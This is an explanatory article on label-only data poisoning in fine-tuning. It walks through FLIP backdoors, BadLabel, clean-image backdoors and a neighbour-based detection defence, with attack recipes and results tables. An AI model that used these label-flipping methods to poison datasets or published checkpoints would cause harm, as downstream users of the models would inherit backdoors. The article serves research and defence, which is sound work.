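# How poisoned labels in fine-tuning affect pre-trained models and what is built on them

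## How a wrong label changes a pre-trained model

Label-only poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone deliberately corrupts the training targets of a dataset but leaves the inputs, such as photographs, emails or questions, unchanged. A model trained on this data may make more mistakes overall, or it may make the particular mistakes the attacker wanted. A label here means anything that training pushes a model to reproduce or prefer, including a class such as "spam", a written answer, a vote for one of two replies, a numerical reward or another model's prediction.

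Most people who build a classifier today start from a pre-trained model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were set by training on broad data. Fine-tuning means training this model further on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The owner of the fine-tuned model can then save its weights as a checkpoint and publish the file for others to download and use as their own starting point.

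Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a clean image model to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal (task A), but someone who supplied the labels flipped some of them. The group publishes its checkpoint, and a university laboratory fine-tunes it again, on its own correctly labelled scans, to find fractures (task B). The laboratory probably has no provenance for the checkpoint, meaning a verifiable record of where the weights, the data and the labels came from. Although the laboratory's own labels are correct, its fracture model may still be worse than it should be. Carry-over is an effect of task A's poisoned labels that remains measurable after the weights are fine-tuned for task B.

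The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned pre-training data as separate threats. The two overlap in the chain from A to B, because the same X-ray labels are fine-tuning data for the hospital group and part of the pre-training data for the laboratory.

### Who can change labels and nothing else

Companies often pay other people to annotate their data, which gives those people control over the labels but not the inputs. A crowd worker, or a firm that employs thousands of annotators, receives images or sentences and returns only labels. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) identify the human-annotated labels used to train large language models as vulnerable in this way.

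Users have the same power wherever a product trains on their feedback. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a collaborative spam filter, where anyone whose email account uses the filter can mislabel their own mail. It also mentions PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that may ask users to check its decisions and then trains on their replies. The paper's third example is "crowdturfing" sites, which connect paying customers with workers who carry out spam campaigns. Researchers who want to detect these campaigns collect training data from the sites, so the administrators can pollute it. This is a less clear case of label poisoning, because they can presumably change more than the labels. People who vote on a chatbot's replies also supply labels, as does the teacher model in distillation, which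 trains a student model on the teacher's outputs.

Goldblum and colleagues point out that an attacker who changes only labels leaves no strange-looking artefacts in the inputs. However, the label no longer fits its input, and a reviewer who compares the two can notice. How much protection this gives depends on whether anybody rechecks the examples and whether the right answer is obvious. A mislabelled borderline X-ray is much harder to catch than a cat labelled "truck".

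### Noise, chosen flips and triggers

Many wrong labels involve no attacker. Random label noise means wrong labels that arise by chance or that an experimenter draws at random. An attacker who flips the same number of labels can choose which examples to mislabel and which wrong label each one gets, and these choices matter a great deal.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Triggerless poisoning worsens or redirects predictions on ordinary inputs, while a backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger, such as a small sticker on a stop sign. To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually adds the trigger to some training images and relabels them, so that the trigger becomes the easiest clue to the wrong class. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies most backdoors as attacks that change both inputs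 and labels. An attacker who can change only labels cannot add the trigger to the training images, but the survey lists one method, FLIP, that plants a backdoor through labels alone.

The early evidence on chosen flips comes from support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) gave a preliminary investigation and proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training points. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert then treated the attack as an optimisation problem, searching for labels that have a high loss under the original classifier but a low loss under the classifier trained on them. When they flipped 20 of 100 training labels in a synthetic two-class problem, random flips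 raised the test error of an SVM with a flexible boundary from 3.2% to 4.0%, while chosen flips raised it to 32.4%. An SVM with a kernel correction withstood random noise but still suffered badly from the chosen flips. In the paper on label contamination, which first appeared in 2015, Xiao and colleagues raised the error on another synthetic problem from 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 10% of labels, on the generous assumption that the attacker has complete knowledge of the system and its training data. Random noise can also do harm. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a result by Manwani and Sastry that the hinge loss, which SVMs minimise, is not robust to uniform label noise.

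### Which weights fine-tuning changes

Unlike an SVM of that period, a modern network has pre-trained layers, and it helps to divide the network into a backbone and a head. The backbone is the stack of layers that turns an input into features, a vector of numbers also called the learned representation. The head is the final layer, or last few layers, and turns features into a prediction for one task. People who reuse a model generally keep the backbone and attach a new head, because the old head's outputs are the classes of the old task.

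Head-only training updates the head and leaves the backbone frozen, or unchanged. This takes little compute because the head is small. A head for two classes on 768 features has 1,536 weights and two offsets, while the backbone may have tens of millions of weights.

Full fine-tuning updates everything, backbone and head alike.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) falls between them. It freezes each original weight matrix M and adds a product of two thin matrices, UV, to some of them, so a layer that computed Mx now computes (M + UV)x. Training changes only U and V. If M has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers; with an inner dimension of 8, U and V together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. LoRA is used because this saves memory. Training still changes the features, even though the original weights stay fixed, because every input now passes through M + UV.

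If the owner publishes the adapter (U and V) as a small separate file, a downloader can restore the clean backbone exactly by deleting that file. If the owner instead adds UV into M and publishes the sum, the downloader needs a copy of the original weights to separate the two.

### How a label reaches the backbone

Write h for the features of one input and W for the head, with one row of weights per class. The head computes a score for each class, s = Wh (leaving out the offsets). The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

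pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The label is a vector y with a 1 in the place of the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. Training tries to lower the cross-entropy loss, L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ, which is small when the labelled class has a high probability. Substituting the softmax into the loss, and using the fact that the entries of y add up to 1, gives

L = −Σᵢ yᵢsᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The derivative with respect to each score is then simply pᵢ − yᵢ. Since s = Wh, the chain rule yields two gradients:

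- for the head, ∂L/∂W = (p − y)hᵀ
- for the features, ∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

A gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way.

The label enters both expressions only through the error p − y, so a wrong label makes the error wrong even when the input is correct. In head-only training, the optimiser updates only the head and never uses the gradient for the features. The backbone after task A is therefore identical to the one the owner downloaded, whatever the labels were. Poisoned labels can ruin performance on task A without affecting the backbone reused for task B.

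In full fine-tuning, backpropagation multiplies the feature gradient by the derivative of the features with respect to each backbone weight, and every layer changes a little. Under LoRA, the same gradient reaches the adapted matrices, but only U and V are updated. If G is the gradient that M would have received, U receives GVᵀ and V receives UᵀG. Implementations commonly initialize U to zero, so the first step changes U alone, and V begins to change afterwards.

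Because the gradient to the features is multiplied by Wᵀ, a new head whose weights start near zero passes almost no gradient back to them in the first few steps, even when every label is wrong. The head has to learn some association between features and classes before a wrong label can change the backbone much.

### Why one wrong label pulls so hard

In a two-class problem, an already good model might give probability 0.95 to an input's true class, a, and 0.05 to the other class, b. The error p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, is (−0.05, 0.05) with the correct label and (0.95, −0.95) with the flipped one, so flipping the label reverses the error's sign and makes it 19 times as large. If w_a and w_b are the rows of the classification head's weight matrix for the two classes, the feature gradient changes from 0.05(w_b − w_a) to 0.95(w_a − w_b). A training step on the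 flipped label therefore pushes the input's features towards class b 19 times as strongly as the correct label would have pushed them towards a. This ratio grows with the model's confidence in the true class, reaching 99 to 1 at a probability of 0.99.

That sounds alarming, and yet a few random flips usually do limited damage, because correct labels on similar inputs pull the other way. Suppose an attacker, or chance, flips a share r of a set of examples that the model has no means of distinguishing from one another. It must give them all the same probability p for the true class. The average pull on the score is

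(1 − r)(p − 1) + rp = p − (1 − r)

which is zero at p = 1 − r. With 10% of labels flipped and p at 0.95, the correct labels contribute 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the flipped ones 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so confidence falls. At p = 0.9 both sides contribute 0.09 and it stops falling. The model has become less sure of itself, but 0.9 is still far above one half and its decision is the same as before. Random flips in both directions would have to exceed 50% to reverse it.

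The direction of the flips matters even when the attacker chooses examples at random. Suppose an attacker relabels a random 10% of the a's as b and leaves the b's alone. Where the two classes overlap, if a share q of the examples truly belongs to a, the share labeled a is now 0.9q. The model therefore predicts b wherever q is below about 0.556, rather than below 0.5. This changes the prediction from a to b for borderline cases but leaves clear cases unaffected.

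### When correct labels no longer outvote wrong ones

The balance at 1 − r favors the correct label only if wrong labels are rare within every group of examples that the model can distinguish from the rest. An attacker can concentrate wrong labels in one such group while keeping them rare in the dataset as a whole. Suppose 100 of 10,000 film reviews mention a certain studio. Flipping the labels on those 100 corrupts only 1% of the data, but within that group r equals 1, so the balance sits at p = 0 and no correct labels remain to pull the model back. Training can then fit both groups by keeping the model's old answers for the other 9,900 reviews and reversing them whenever the studio's name appears.

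A linear head on a frozen backbone can learn such an exception only if the studio's name is already readable from the features. Full fine-tuning can change the features to make the name readable. A backdoor is the same kind of exception, with a trigger in place of the studio's name. An attacker who can change only labels can't add the trigger to the inputs, so they have to find label flips on unmodified inputs that teach the model the trigger.

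Correct labels also fail to outweigh a wrong one when a model memorises single examples. A large network can in effect treat each training input as a group of one, so a wrong label has no correct ones in its group to offset it. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which deep networks reached zero training error on completely random labels but failed on test data. Weight decay and dropout, the standard ways to discourage overfitting, did not prevent this memorisation.

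In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) measured both failures in the same experiments, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To choose which labels to flip, they trained a network on the correct labels for 120 epochs (passes over the data) and kept a running score of how well each possible label fitted each image. They selected the images with the lowest scores and gave each one its worst-fitting class. They then trained networks in the ordinary way on data with either random or chosen flips, and recorded test accuracy at the best epoch and averaged over the last ten.

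| Labels flipped | Random, best epoch | Random, last ten | Chosen, best epoch | Chosen, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.21% | 82.55% | 76.76% | 75.31% |
| 40% | 79.90% | 64.79% | 58.79% | 55.72% |
| 60% | 69.79% | 41.43% | 39.64% | 35.66% |
| 80% | 43.00% | 17.20% | 17.80% | 13.44% |

With 40% of labels flipped at random, the network loses 15 points between its best epoch and the end of training. This drop is typical of memorisation, in which the network first fits what the images of a class have in common and later fits the individual mistakes. When an attacker chooses which labels to flip and flips the same share, the network loses only 3 points over that period, because most of the damage is there from the start. Zhang and colleagues found that the attacker's wrong labels lay in clusters far from the boundaries between classes, forming a pattern that the network fitted before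 the correct labels.

Stopping early therefore helps a good deal against random flips but very little against flips chosen by an adversary. The "best epoch" figures also overstate the benefit, since finding that epoch takes correctly labelled test data. Methods built for random noise did not solve the problem either. DivideMix, which treats examples with a low loss as correctly labelled, reached 95.08% with 40% random flips but only 58.44% with 40% chosen flips, which is no better than ordinary training.

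The table also shows that the balance argument is idealised. If 80% of labels in a ten-class problem move at random to the other nine classes, the true class keeps 20% of its labels and each wrong class gets roughly 9%, so the model should still predict the true class. Yet the best accuracy was 43.00%, because the pull of the labels in a finite dataset does not match the average that the algebra assumes. Zhang and colleagues also describe no pre-trained starting point for these CIFAR-10 runs. A pre-trained backbone already has useful features and may resist some of this effect, but measuring how much would require experiments on fine-tuning itself.

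Researchers do not agree on which labels an attacker should flip. Bal and colleagues argue for flipping those of the support vectors, the training points that fix an SVM's boundary, and say that flips farthest from the boundary are easy to spot. BadLabel's flips lie far from the boundary and do great harm. In the SVM experiments of Xiao and colleagues, flipping the 20 points nearest the boundary raised the flexible classifier's error only from 3.2% to 3.5%, while flipping the 20 farthest raised it to 26.5%. These results can all be true, because the support vectors and the nearest points are not quite the same set, but they suggest that a defence that checks only points near the boundary would miss many harmful flips.

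### Three places to look for damage

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test inputs, measures how triggerless poisoning affects predictions on task A. A backdoor can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, so measuring its effect also requires the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label.

Neither figure measures how the features changed. With two classes, the head's probabilities depend on h only through its component along the direction w_a − w_b. If there are 768 features, they can shift in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to it without changing any task A prediction. The gradient with respect to each training example's features points along that one line, but all inputs share the backbone's weights, so a step that moves one X-ray's features along the line will generally move other images' features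 in other directions too. The features must therefore be measured separately, for instance by comparing the vectors directly or by training a fresh linear head on them with correct labels. The baseline should be a model with the same fine-tuning on clean labels, because comparing with the original pre-trained model would count the normal effects of learning task A as damage.

The laboratory in the example cares about performance on task B. A fair test runs the same second fine-tuning, with correct labels, from two checkpoints that differ only in whether task A's labels were poisoned. Changed features may not hurt performance, since task B may not depend on the directions that moved. The effect also depends on which weights the laboratory updates. If it trains only a new head, it keeps the hospital group's backbone as it is; if it updates all the weights, it may overwrite the damage. Goldblum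 and colleagues report roughly that pattern for basic backdoors that attackers planted during pre-training, which could still do harm when the victim retrained only the last layer but almost disappeared under full fine-tuning. However, those attackers had altered inputs as well as labels, and others have since designed triggers specifically to survive fine-tuning.

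## Flipped labels and a frozen vision transformer

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), the method mentioned earlier for planting a backdoor through labels alone. Given a trigger and a target class, FLIP searches for labels that will install the backdoor when somebody else trains on them. In the paper's main experiments, the images come from CIFAR-10, the trigger is a faint sinusoidal ripple across the whole image, and the attacker wants the model to classify trucks with the trigger as deer.

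Ideally the attacker would choose the labels that maximise attack success + λ × clean accuracy, both measured on the model trained on those labels. λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. Solving this directly would require backpropagating through the entire training run to find how each label affects the final model, which takes far too much computation. FLIP instead solves a problem about single training steps.

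### From a visible backdoor to a list of flips

The attacker first installs the backdoor in the ordinary way, on their own machine. They copy all 5,000 truck images in the training set, add the trigger to the copies, label the copies "deer" and mix them with the 50,000 clean images. They train a ResNet-32, a small convolutional network with about half a million weights, for 20 epochs and save its weights roughly four times per epoch. Jha and colleagues call this network the expert model. The attacker never shares it and uses the saved weights only as a record of how the weights change while a network learns the backdoor. The main experiments use 50 experts, each starting from different random weights.

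In the second stage, the attacker gives every clean image a soft label, which is a probability for each class instead of a single class. They pick a saved checkpoint θₖ at random and take two separate training steps from it. The first step uses the batch that the expert trained on, including the triggered trucks, and leads to weights θₖ₊₁. For the second step, the attacker swaps each triggered truck for its clean original and each label for the current soft label, which leads to weights φₖ₊₁. The matching loss is the squared distance between the two results, divided by the squared length of the expert's step:

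L = ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

Without the division, the early steps would dominate because their gradients are much larger. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to lower this loss, moves on to another checkpoint and continues for 25 passes through the data.

A crowd worker has to return a single class, though, so the third stage rounds the soft labels to hard ones. The attacker scores each image by taking the largest logit (the number that goes into the softmax) among the wrong classes and subtracting the logit of the correct class. The attacker then changes the labels of the m images with the highest scores, each to the wrong class with the largest logit, and leaves all other labels correct. A larger m makes the backdoor stronger but lowers clean accuracy more.

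None of this takes much computing. Jha and colleagues estimate that training one expert takes about ten minutes and finding the labels takes 40 minutes. With a single expert, they still reached 98.0% attack success at 1,000 flips.

### Why matching gradients can replace the trigger

A training image affects a network only through the gradient it contributes. If g is the gradient from the expert's batch, g′ the gradient from the clean images with soft labels, and η the learning rate, then θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηg and φₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηg′. Substituting these into the loss gives

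L = ‖g − g′‖² / ‖g‖²

When L = 0, training on the clean images changes the weights exactly as training on the triggered ones would. If that held at every step, the victim's network would end up identical to the expert. When L = 1, a training step with the soft labels is no better than no step.

The head gradient from the previous section, (p − y)hᵀ, suggests how labels alone can achieve a partial match. The one-hot labels of the two classes are e_truck and e_deer. A triggered truck with features h* and the label "deer" contributes (p − e_deer)h*ᵀ. While the model still confidently predicts "truck", p is close to e_truck, and the contribution is roughly (e_truck − e_deer)h*ᵀ. A clean truck with features h and a flipped label contributes roughly (e_truck − e_deer)hᵀ. The two gradients differ only in the features, so the attacker needs clean trucks whose features resemble those of triggered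 trucks.

The thousands of correctly labelled trucks counteract the flipped labels along the features that all trucks share, but less so along whatever sets the flipped trucks apart. If that difference points in the same direction as the trigger's effect on the features, the model learns to raise the score for "deer" in that direction. It will then classify a triggered truck as a deer, even though no training image contained the trigger. Randomly chosen trucks don't share such a difference.

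The match can't be exact, because a batch of 256 images with ten classes gives the attacker at most 2,560 numbers to adjust, against half a million weights, but it gets close enough to work. When Jha and colleagues tracked the gradient from their soft labels, it agreed with the gradient from clean data for about the first 200 batches, a little under one epoch. It then turned abruptly towards the expert's gradient, and the matching loss dropped at the same point. The expert also has to learn something first, since 1,000 flips gave only 12.1% attack success with untrained experts and 85.0% after one epoch of expert training.

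### A thousand flips on CIFAR-10

For the main test, Jha and colleagues trained new ResNet-32s from scratch on the flipped labels. The attacker knew the training images, the architecture and the optimiser, but not the random initial weights or the order of the batches. The results below are averages over ten models, with attack success first and clean accuracy in brackets.

| Labels flipped | FLIP, ripple trigger | Random trucks, ripple trigger | FLIP, three-pixel trigger |
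|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.2% (91.73%) | 7.7% (91.71%) | 10.8% (91.24%) |
| 1,000 | 99.4% (90.68%) | 16.2% (90.95%) | 21.2% (90.00%) |
| 1,500 | 99.8% (89.87%) | 23.0% (90.04%) | 29.9% (88.92%) |

In the ripple experiments' setup, clean accuracy was 92.38% without any flips, so flipping 1,000 labels, or 2% of them, lowered it by 1.7 points. Flipping the same number of randomly chosen trucks to "deer" lowered accuracy about as much but produced hardly any backdoor. Choosing the trucks whose pixels best matched the ripple did little better than chance, at 17.9%, so FLIP does more than find pictures that look like the trigger.

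Random flips reached a 94.9% attack success rate when Jha and colleagues flipped 5,000 trucks, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training trucks. With all of them labelled "deer", nothing trains the model to predict "truck", with or without the trigger. Clean accuracy fell 9.4 points to 82.97%, nearly the drop expected from losing one of the ten classes entirely. The attack success rate alone would make this look like a good backdoor.

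The same arithmetic applies to FLIP's own results. If the entire 1.7-point loss at 1,000 flips fell on trucks, about 17% of clean trucks would be misclassified, compared with 99.4% of triggered ones, so the trigger must cause most of the errors on triggered trucks. The loss does seem to fall mainly on the source class. Xu, Yang and colleagues repeated the attack for the extended version of *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) and found that accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average but by 13.3 points on the source class. An owner who checks accuracy class by class is more likely to notice this drop than one who checks only the average.

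FLIP clearly fails with the three-pixel trigger, which changes the colour of three fixed pixels. At 1,500 flips, clean accuracy was 3.65 points lower than without flips. If that loss fell entirely on trucks, it would amount to over a third of them, and ordinary confusion between trucks and deer could account for the whole 29.9%. Jha and colleagues do not report how many trucks without the trigger were classified as deer, which would settle the question. Their third trigger, a small black-and-white patch in each corner, worked better than the ripple and reached 95.3% with 300 flips. A likely reason the three-pixel trigger did worse is that almost no clean photographs share features with it, while some share features with a ripple or a high-contrast patch.

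FLIP is less sensitive to some other changes. With 1,500 flips, the attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time when the ripple had to work on every class except deer, rather than just on trucks. The same number gave 95.2% on CIFAR-100, but success levelled off at about 57% on Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder. Success depends heavily on how much of the training set the attacker can see. With 1,500 flips, an attacker who could see 60% of it reached 92.4%, but one who could see 20% reached only 21.8%, so a firm that annotates a whole dataset is in a much stronger position than a single crowd worker.

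### The same flips on a pre-trained model

All these networks started from random weights. In an appendix, Jha and colleagues also tried FLIP on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention. They used a ViT-B-16 with about 86 million weights, pre-trained on ImageNet-1K (a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes), and froze every layer except the classification head. They presumably used the ripple trigger, as in their other comparisons of architectures. The flipped labels came from experts with a different architecture, either a ResNet-32 or the much larger VGG-19, both convolutional networks.

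With 1,500 flips from the ResNet-32 experts, attack success on the vision transformer was 40.2%, with 94.27% clean accuracy. With flips from the VGG-19 experts, the figures were 30.7% and 93.98%. Jha and colleagues describe the attack as still "quite strong" here, which seems to overstate the result. At 1,000 flips, the ResNet labels reached 31.1% success on the transformer, compared with 99.4% on another ResNet-32. Going from 1,000 to 1,500 flips raised attack success on the transformer by nine points with the ResNet labels but only half a point with the VGG labels.

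Even so, the backdoor is probably real. At 150 flips, only 1.6% of triggered trucks were classified as deer, so the ripple alone does not cause the error. Clean accuracy fell by 1.15 points between 150 and 1,500 flips. Even if that whole drop came from trucks, it would explain errors on only about 11% of them, so the trigger accounts for most of the 40.2%.

The other results at 1,500 flips show why we cannot conclude that pre-training, or freezing, protects a model against more than half of the attack.

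| Labels designed on | Model trained on them | Weights trained | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | all | 99.8% | 89.87% |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | all | 98.0% | 91.75% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | all | 82.4% | 92.17% |
| ResNet-32 | VGG-19 | all | 63.0% | 90.63% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | all | 69.5% | 90.44% |
| ResNet-32 | pre-trained ViT-B-16 | head only | 40.2% | 94.27% |
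| VGG-19 | pre-trained ViT-B-16 | head only | 30.7% | 93.98% |

Architecture alone makes a large difference. The same labels, designed on a ResNet-32, gave 98.0% on a ResNet-18 and 63.0% on a VGG-19, with no pre-training or freezing. The mismatch between the attacker's network and the victim's explains little of that gap, because labels designed on a VGG-19 did only slightly better on a VGG-19, at 69.5%. On the ResNet-18, labels designed on a different network worked better than labels designed on a ResNet-18. Some architectures seem harder to backdoor in this way.

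The transformer differs from the ResNet-18 in architecture, starting weights and the share of weights that training updates. Jha and colleagues also enlarged its input images from 32 to 224 pixels a side and used a different learning rate. Any of these differences could have lowered the success rate. Separating their effects would require at least a transformer trained from scratch, the pre-trained transformer with all layers unfrozen, and a pre-trained ResNet-18, both frozen and unfrozen. Jha and colleagues also didn't use a transformer to design the labels, so the 40.2% success rate is for a poorly informed attacker, and a better-informed one might do much better.

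The 40.2% figure may not be typical. In the extended version of their paper, Xu and colleagues also trained a ViT-B-16 on FLIP's labels for CIFAR-10, again with 3% of labels flipped, and measured 3.4% attack success at 95.2% clean accuracy. They used a different expert network and tried to plant a backdoor on all classes instead of only trucks, which is harder. Their description of the training settings mentions neither pre-training nor freezing, although 95.2% would be unusually high for a transformer of this size without pre-training. The two experiments differ too much for either to refute the other.

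### A poisoned head on clean features

The most important limit of the frozen experiment is that the flipped labels could change only the classification head. In a standard ViT-B-16, the head for ten classes is a linear layer on 768 features, with 7,690 weights and biases, or about 0.009% of the model. Anyone who used the classifier as published would therefore get the backdoor, but keeping only the backbone would avoid the damage.

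ImageNet pre-training evidently left enough of the ripple in the transformer's features for a linear head to detect it, at least some of the time. The flipped trucks must also resemble triggered trucks in those features, although the attacker selected them with a small ResNet that had not been trained on ImageNet. Jha and colleagues suspect that certain images have an intrinsic relationship with the trigger that depends only weakly on the network. The results with the frozen transformer give that idea some support, but the results with the three-pixel trigger suggest that the relationship does not exist for every trigger.

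### Triggers that the images already contain

If a trigger works only when clean images share some of its features, an attacker who can choose the trigger should pick a feature the images already have. Researchers call these attacks clean-image backdoors. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by Rong and colleagues, gives the example of relabelling every photograph taken on a cloudy day, so that cloudy weather becomes the trigger. Their own attack uses a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom-right corner. The attacker relabels the images whose sums exceed a high threshold, and later alters that corner of a new image slightly to push its sum over the threshold. According to Xu and colleagues, this attack succeeds less than 50% of the time even on CIFAR-10.

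Xu and colleagues use a generative network to find the feature instead. Their generator takes a photograph, its true class and a switch that is on or off, and produces a realistic version of the photograph. A second network learns to infer the switch setting from that version. Training the two together favours a difference that is easy to detect, occurs naturally among real images and has little to do with the class. On CIFAR-10, it was mostly colour. The attacker uses the second network to find the real training images that most resemble those generated with the switch on, and relabels them. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker passes a new image through the generator with the switch on.

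With 1% of labels changed, this method reached 100% attack success on the ViT-B-16 at 94.5% clean accuracy, compared with 3.4% attack success for FLIP. A vision transformer is therefore not inherently resistant to label-only backdoors. The comparison is not quite like for like, since the generator redraws the whole image and receives its true class, while FLIP must use a trigger fixed in advance. A natural trigger also has a drawback for the attacker. If 1% of training images have the feature, roughly 1% of ordinary test images will too, and the model will tend to misclassify them even when nobody is attacking.

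### Combinations of labels as triggers

The clearest use of a pre-trained backbone in this literature is in multi-label tasks, where a model lists everything it finds in a picture. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) used a combination of objects as the trigger. They worked with MS-COCO, a collection of about 122,000 everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They took the pictures that contained a person, a car and a traffic light, about 1.5% of the training set, and deleted "traffic light" from their annotations. The attack needs no optimisation, because an attacker can use the annotations to find the pictures that contain the trigger. As in the earlier film studio example, the wrong labels are rare in the dataset but cover every example in one recognisable group.

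ML-Decoder, a model trained on these annotations, missed the traffic light in 89.1% of test pictures with all three objects. A second model, ML-GCN, missed it in 96.1%. Chen and colleagues counted only pictures that a clean model had got right, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate these figures much. ML-Decoder's mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks pictures for each kind of object, fell only from 90.0% to 89.5%. The attacker could also make the model report a truck that was not there, or a truck in place of another object. Shorter combinations worked better, because a long one has many sub-combinations whose correct labels counteract the false ones.

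Overall precision also understates the damage here. On Pascal VOC 2007, a smaller collection with 20 kinds of object, Xu and colleagues tried the attack with every suitable source class, and it succeeded 87.5% of the time on average. Mean average precision was 91.8% overall but 74.8% for the source class. Their own attack succeeded only 67.5% of the time but kept precision for the source class at 93.5%.

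ML-Decoder starts from a pre-trained backbone. Chen and colleagues describe ordinary training and don't mention freezing the backbone, so the false annotations probably changed it as well as the head, unlike in the frozen transformer. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared frozen and unfrozen versions of the same pre-trained backbone on the same poisoned labels, so their success rates can't show how much of a backdoor is in the features.

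In a follow-up test that comes close to the question, Chen and colleagues froze the backbone of the backdoored ML-Decoder and fine-tuned the rest for five epochs on 5,000 clean pictures. The attack success rate was still 65%. The backdoor could equally have survived in the backbone's features or in the head, which they kept and went on training. Chen and colleagues suspect it survived because the fine-tuning set contained too few pictures with the trigger; at the training set's rate of 1.5%, there would have been about 75. Training a fresh head on the frozen backbone, with plenty of correctly labelled pictures containing the trigger, would show whether the backdoor survived in the backbone or the head.

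In another test, they fine-tuned all the weights on 10,000 clean pictures, which they had also transformed to disrupt possible triggers. Attack success fell from about 90% to 38%, but precision on clean pictures also fell, from about 90% to 70%. Some of the backdoor may have disappeared only because the model had become worse at recognising objects of any kind.

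## What poisoned labels do to image features

Flipped labels can change the features of a network that trains all its layers, unlike those of the frozen vision transformer, but it is hard to measure how. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, used a defence to study this. They ran the same tests for wrong labels on several sets of features, using labels that FLIP had corrupted. Since the images, labels and tests stayed the same, any difference in the results had to come from the features.

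Their experiments use CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels (3%) and the ripple trigger. For truck to deer, they used the labels Jha and colleagues had released, and they generated their own for dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck. In the dog-to-cat set, 1,416 of the flips are on dog images, and all but one change the label to "cat". They attacked a ResNet-32 trained from scratch for 200 epochs. Without a defence, it classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer and 94.7% of triggered dogs as cats.

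Dey and Islam compared features from three sources:

- the poisoned ResNet-32, which produces 64 features just before its head
- a second ResNet-32 with the same training recipe but correct labels
- DINOv2, a public vision transformer pre-trained on web images without labels, in a small version with 384 features and a larger one with 768

They kept DINOv2 frozen, so no CIFAR-10 label influenced its features.

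### Scoring a suspicious label

The neighbour disagreement score compares an image's label with the labels of the k images whose features are most similar to its own:

d(i) = (neighbours whose label differs from that of image i) / k

Dey and Islam mostly used k = 20. If the 20 nearest neighbours of a dog image are 18 images labelled "dog" and two labelled "cat", the image scores 0.1 with its correct label and 0.9 if an attacker relabels it "cat".

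The prototype score uses class averages instead. Write fᵢ for the features of image i and μ_c for the average features of all images labelled c, with every vector scaled to length 1. Then

p(i) = max_c ⟨fᵢ, μ_c⟩ − ⟨fᵢ, μ_label(i)⟩

where the angle brackets are the inner product, which measures similarity. The score is zero when the image resembles its labelled class more than any other, as about 92% of the images do in DINOv2's features. Flipped images distort the averages, because the defender doesn't know which ones to leave out. Dey and Islam's main version therefore drops the 20% of each class farthest from its average and computes the average again. It is called the prototype audit below.

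Either score ranks the images, ideally with the 1,500 flipped ones at the top. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random flipped image scores higher than a random correctly labelled one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) averages precision, the share of flagged images that are flipped, as the defender moves down the list and finds more of the flips. It depends much more on the top of the ranking than AUROC does. With 3% of labels flipped, guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.03.

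AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when flips are rare. Suppose 1,500 correctly labelled images rank above all the flips, and the other 47,000 rank below them. Each flip outranks 97% of the correctly labelled images, so AUROC is 0.969. But a defender who deletes the top 1,500 images removes no flips, and AUPRC is only about 0.31.

### Flipped dogs among the cats

On dog to cat, the neighbour test reached an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned model's features, barely better than guessing. It reached 0.967 on the small DINOv2's features and 0.995 on those of the ResNet-32 trained with correct labels. The AUPRC figures show the same pattern for both scores:

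| Score and class pair | Poisoned ResNet-32 | DINOv2, small | DINOv2, large | ResNet-32, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, truck to deer | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Neighbour, dog to cat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Prototype, truck to deer | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Prototype, dog to cat | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The poisoned model does badly on the neighbour test because it has already fitted the labels being tested. Its head is linear, so it can classify a dog image relabelled "cat" as a cat only if the backbone puts the image's features on the cat side of the boundary. The image's nearest neighbours are then mostly cats, and its label looks normal. Jha and colleagues saw signs of this earlier in a two-dimensional projection of the features, where the flipped images began to merge with the target class. The neighbour test measures this movement, which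 they did not do.

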